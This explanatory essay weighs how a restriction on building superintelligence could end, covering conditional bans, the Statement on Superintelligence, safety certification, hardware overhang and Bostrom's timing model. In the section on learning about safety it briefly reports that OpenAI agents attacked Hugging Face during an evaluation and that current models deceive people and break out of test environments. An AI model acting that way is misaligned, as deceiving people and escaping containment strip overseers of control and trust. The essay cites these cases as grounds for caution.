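If the United States and China agree to stop, the terms for starting again will determine whether they avoid the Singularity or only postpone it. A restriction can end on a fixed date, when developers meet a condition, or when lawmakers repeal it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, as Mowshowitz recounts in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. A fixed-length pause ends whether or not anyone has learned anything, so it can only postpone a Singularity. A restriction that lasts until developers show that superintelligence is safe allows only a safe Singularity, provided their evidence is correct. If nobody can ever produce that evidence, the restriction prevents the Singularity for as long as it is enforced.

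### Permanent and conditional bans

Even a permanent ban, like the one on superintelligence in the Sanders–Casar bill, lasts only until a majority wants to repeal it, because one legislature cannot bind the next. It is therefore a less certain way to avoid every kind of Singularity than it looks. It may end because an election changes the majority, whereas a conditional ban at least specifies the evidence that should end it.

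Conditional bans can also become permanent. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* argues that governments tend to extend temporary bans. When a ban is due to expire, the coalition that won it still exists and has the status quo on its side, while the industry that opposed it has less money and influence. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) thinks this danger is greatest under a tightly enforced international ban, because AI development could not continue anywhere. He compares the officials in charge to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps deciding to wait a little longer.

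A treaty can also end too early, because either of its founders can leave. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may have to weigh the risk of a secret project building superintelligence against the risk of building it themselves. A government that feared the secret project more would lift the ban even if no one had met the condition.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known conditional prohibition is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, reported in Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (22 October 2025). It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it.

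The Statement has 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a parallel petition. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (Hardin, 2026) lists as signatories the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, five Nobel laureates, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, and a papal adviser on AI. Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice also signed. Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

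The condition on scientific consensus requires scientists to agree that superintelligence *will* be built safely, so a scientist who trusted the method but not the company would have to say no. There was no such consensus in 2023. In a survey from that year cited by Scher and colleagues, 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, from AI that outperforms humans at every task.

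A regulator could ask 100 independent experts to estimate the chance that a design would cause a catastrophe, and set a limit of 0.1%. If 90 of them answer 0.01% and ten answer 20%, the average is about 2%, twenty times the limit, even though most of the panel puts the risk below it. If the regulator used the average, one expert who answered 20% could block the design, because that answer alone would add 0.2 percentage points to it, twice the limit. Experts such as Yampolskiy, who think control is impossible, might never change their minds. Lawmakers would therefore have to decide in advance how much dissent to overrule.

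Scher and colleagues suggest conditions that are easier to check. Researchers would need a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (getting AI to do what people intend). Lifting the restriction would also require strong controls on misuse and a single, cautious development project under global monitoring.

*Public support* matters as a condition because people may reject even a safe superintelligence, for example if it would take their jobs or give a few people too much power. The Future of Life Institute's own US poll found that 64% wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, and that 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll does not show this, because someone can want regulation and still want to win the race.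 A referendum or a parliamentary vote would be a better test than a poll whose sponsor chose the wording. The poll also covered only Americans, who are about 4% of the people superintelligence would affect.

### Who would certify that it is safe

In Shapira's debate *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Tegmark said that companies should have to persuade independent experts with no money at stake, as drug companies do. He also cited nuclear reactors, whose builders may not start construction until they have calculated that a meltdown will happen less than once in 10,000 years. With a limit for each reactor, the total risk still grows with the number of reactors. If 400 reactors were exactly at that limit, there would be a meltdown every 25 years on average. A single superintelligence could end humanity, so the limit for superintelligence would have to apply to the combined risk from all systems.

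Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, replied that aviation regulators don't ask a manufacturer to prove that an aeroplane will never crash. They check the aeroplane's parts against standards that engineers developed through long experience, and nobody has such standards for general-purpose AI. He also expected industries threatened by AI to use the regulator against it, for example by demanding proof that a model will not cause job losses. This is a good objection to giving the regulator a vague mandate, but a law could limit the review to catastrophic harm.

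Commercial pressure favors lifting the restriction. A company that fails can apply again, but a mistaken approval may be irreversible. If reviewers had a 3% chance each year of approving an unsafe system, the chance of at least one such mistake within 30 years would be 60%. Companies can also try to sway public opinion. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, remembers hearing there that "we need to sell the public on AGI". Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge to pause suggests that a standard can easily weaken once a company finds it costly. Lawmakers should therefore write the standard before any company is close to meeting it, and bar reviewers from later working for the companies they judge.

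### Learning about safety without building the system

Ball's main objection is that nobody can find out whether superintelligence is safe without building "at least big parts of it". Under a ban, only a specially approved group could do that research, and he fears it would become a monopoly or a global cartel of governments. According to Mowshowitz, Ball said he would have kept quiet if the Statement had asked people never to build superintelligence. The "until proven safe" part worried him, though Kokotajlo had assumed it was a concession to people like Ball. He has a point, because if a ban also forbids the experiments needed to lift it, it is permanent in practice.

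Bostrom also thinks the most useful safety research needs the real system. He expects a "safety windfall" once developers can build AGI, with very rapid progress for weeks or months and fast progress for about another year. Progress would then slow as researchers ran out of easier problems. He therefore recommends moving quickly towards AGI and being prepared to pause briefly before deploying it fully.

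This plan assumes that developers can contain the system while they study it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, so a system can be dangerous well before it is deployed.

Researchers will also have plenty of work to do on existing models until they can make them trustworthy. These models deceive people and break out of their test environments, and nobody knows how to stop them reliably. As Amodei argued, they are also far better research subjects than the models of 2023. But success with today's models would be only partial evidence that the same methods work on much stronger ones, so someone would eventually have to build a slightly stronger model and check. A regulator could allow this in small steps and stop when a method failed.

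### Hardware overhang

Lifting the restriction suddenly could be more dangerous than the progress it prevented. If chips and algorithms keep improving while the restriction stops developers from training larger models, they can make a large jump as soon as it ends. The gap between what developers have built and what they could quickly build is called a *hardware overhang*.

Suppose that each year a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation and that algorithms become three times as efficient. A developer that spends the same amount on one training run every year then gets 4.2 times as much out of it each time. After a three-year pause, the next run compares with the last one before the pause as follows:

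| What continues during the pause | Size of the next run |
|---|---|
| Neither chips nor algorithms improve | 1 times |
| Only chips improve | 2.7 times |
| Only algorithms improve | 27 times |
| Both improve | 74 times |
| Both improve, and the developer saves its training budget | 296 times |

Without the pause, the developer would have made the same 74-fold increase, but in three steps, with time to study each new model. If it saves its budget for three years and spends it along with the fourth year's, the jump is four times as large as the one from the held-back progress alone. The developer can only do this if enough chips are for sale, so a limit on chip production would make the last row much less likely. On these figures, restricting research on algorithms does more than freezing chip designs. MIRI's draft agreement restricts both.

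The result depends heavily on the assumptions. A commenter on *Against argument from overhang risk* imagined three generations of chips in three years, each providing four times as much computation per dollar as the last, for a 64-fold increase overall. That pace is too fast, because the consumer chips in the example have come out about every two years.

History offers little support for large jumps after a pause. AI Impacts looked through several hundred graphs of technological progress and found only one case where growth sped up after an outside event had paused it. The land speed record stalled in 1939 because of the war, while jet engines improved in aircraft. Once drivers put jet engines in cars in 1963, the record rose extremely fast for two years, but it did not quite return to its earlier trend. AI Impacts suggests three reasons why such jumps are rare: bans rarely end completely,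 investors and talented people leave a banned field, and chipmakers improve their products more slowly after losing major customers. The last two reasons are weaker for AI if companies can keep selling their existing models, since they would still have money, staff and a need for chips.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* adds that an overhang matters only if the restriction ends suddenly or developers evade it, and they can then catch up. They might not catch up fully, because a very large training run probably goes better after practice on a smaller one. The simplest remedy is to raise the limit gradually. If a regulator let the effective size of runs double every six months, runs would take just over three years to grow 74-fold, and the regulator could stop the increases at any step.

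### The cost of waiting

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that every delay in settling space loses an enormous number of possible future lives, but concluded that safety matters far more than speed. If civilization could last a billion years, waiting ten million years would lose only 1% of its future. Reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point would therefore justify a delay of about that length.

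His 2026 paper reaches a very different result because it counts only people who are already alive. About 170,000 of them die every day. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 more years to live on average, and that medicine from a successful superintelligence would give them 1,400. If the choice is between launching it now and never launching it, a launch with probability *x* of killing everyone increases life expectancy when

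(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 97%.

If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33%.

People can also wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let *p* be the risk of launching today, *r* the rate at which research reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. In Bostrom's basic model, the best time to wait is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

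or zero if the formula gives a negative number. If launching today had a 50% chance of killing everyone, his formula would give these results:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

A long wait is hard to justify if research is very slow, because people die of other causes faster than the launch becomes safer, or if it is very fast, because they soon have little left to gain by waiting.

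The model probably overstates the harm of waiting. It uses a death rate of 2.5% a year, but the world's 170,000 deaths a day amount to about 0.76% of the population a year. With that rate, the best wait in the second row rises from nine years to about 20, or somewhat less because today's population will get older. Bostrom also found that valuing later years of life less usually lengthens the best wait, and that a treatment for ageing developed without superintelligence could lengthen it considerably.

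Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. But a patient accepts the risk for himself, whereas a developer would impose it on everyone, including children who could expect to live another 70 years without superintelligence. This is a strong reason to require public support, as the Statement does. The statistician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's position accelerationist and, in present circumstances, "abhorrent". Bostrom says *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does not by itself support any particular policy. In a note to the forum version, he adds that he had also planned to analyse how to minimise existential risk, but left it for later. Anyone who gives much weight to future generations should favour waiting far longer than his tables suggest.

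### What to advance in the meantime

*Differential technological development*, a term Bostrom introduced in 2002, is the policy of developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. During a restriction, governments could fund research on making existing models honest, which would help meet the exit condition sooner, and on tamper-resistant chips, which would make the restriction easier to maintain. Medical research with specialised AI should also have priority, because every disease it cures reduces the harm done by waiting. The policy is harder to apply to research that makes AI both safer and more capable. A regulator could allow such research on existing models but require separate permission to use the results in training a stronger one.
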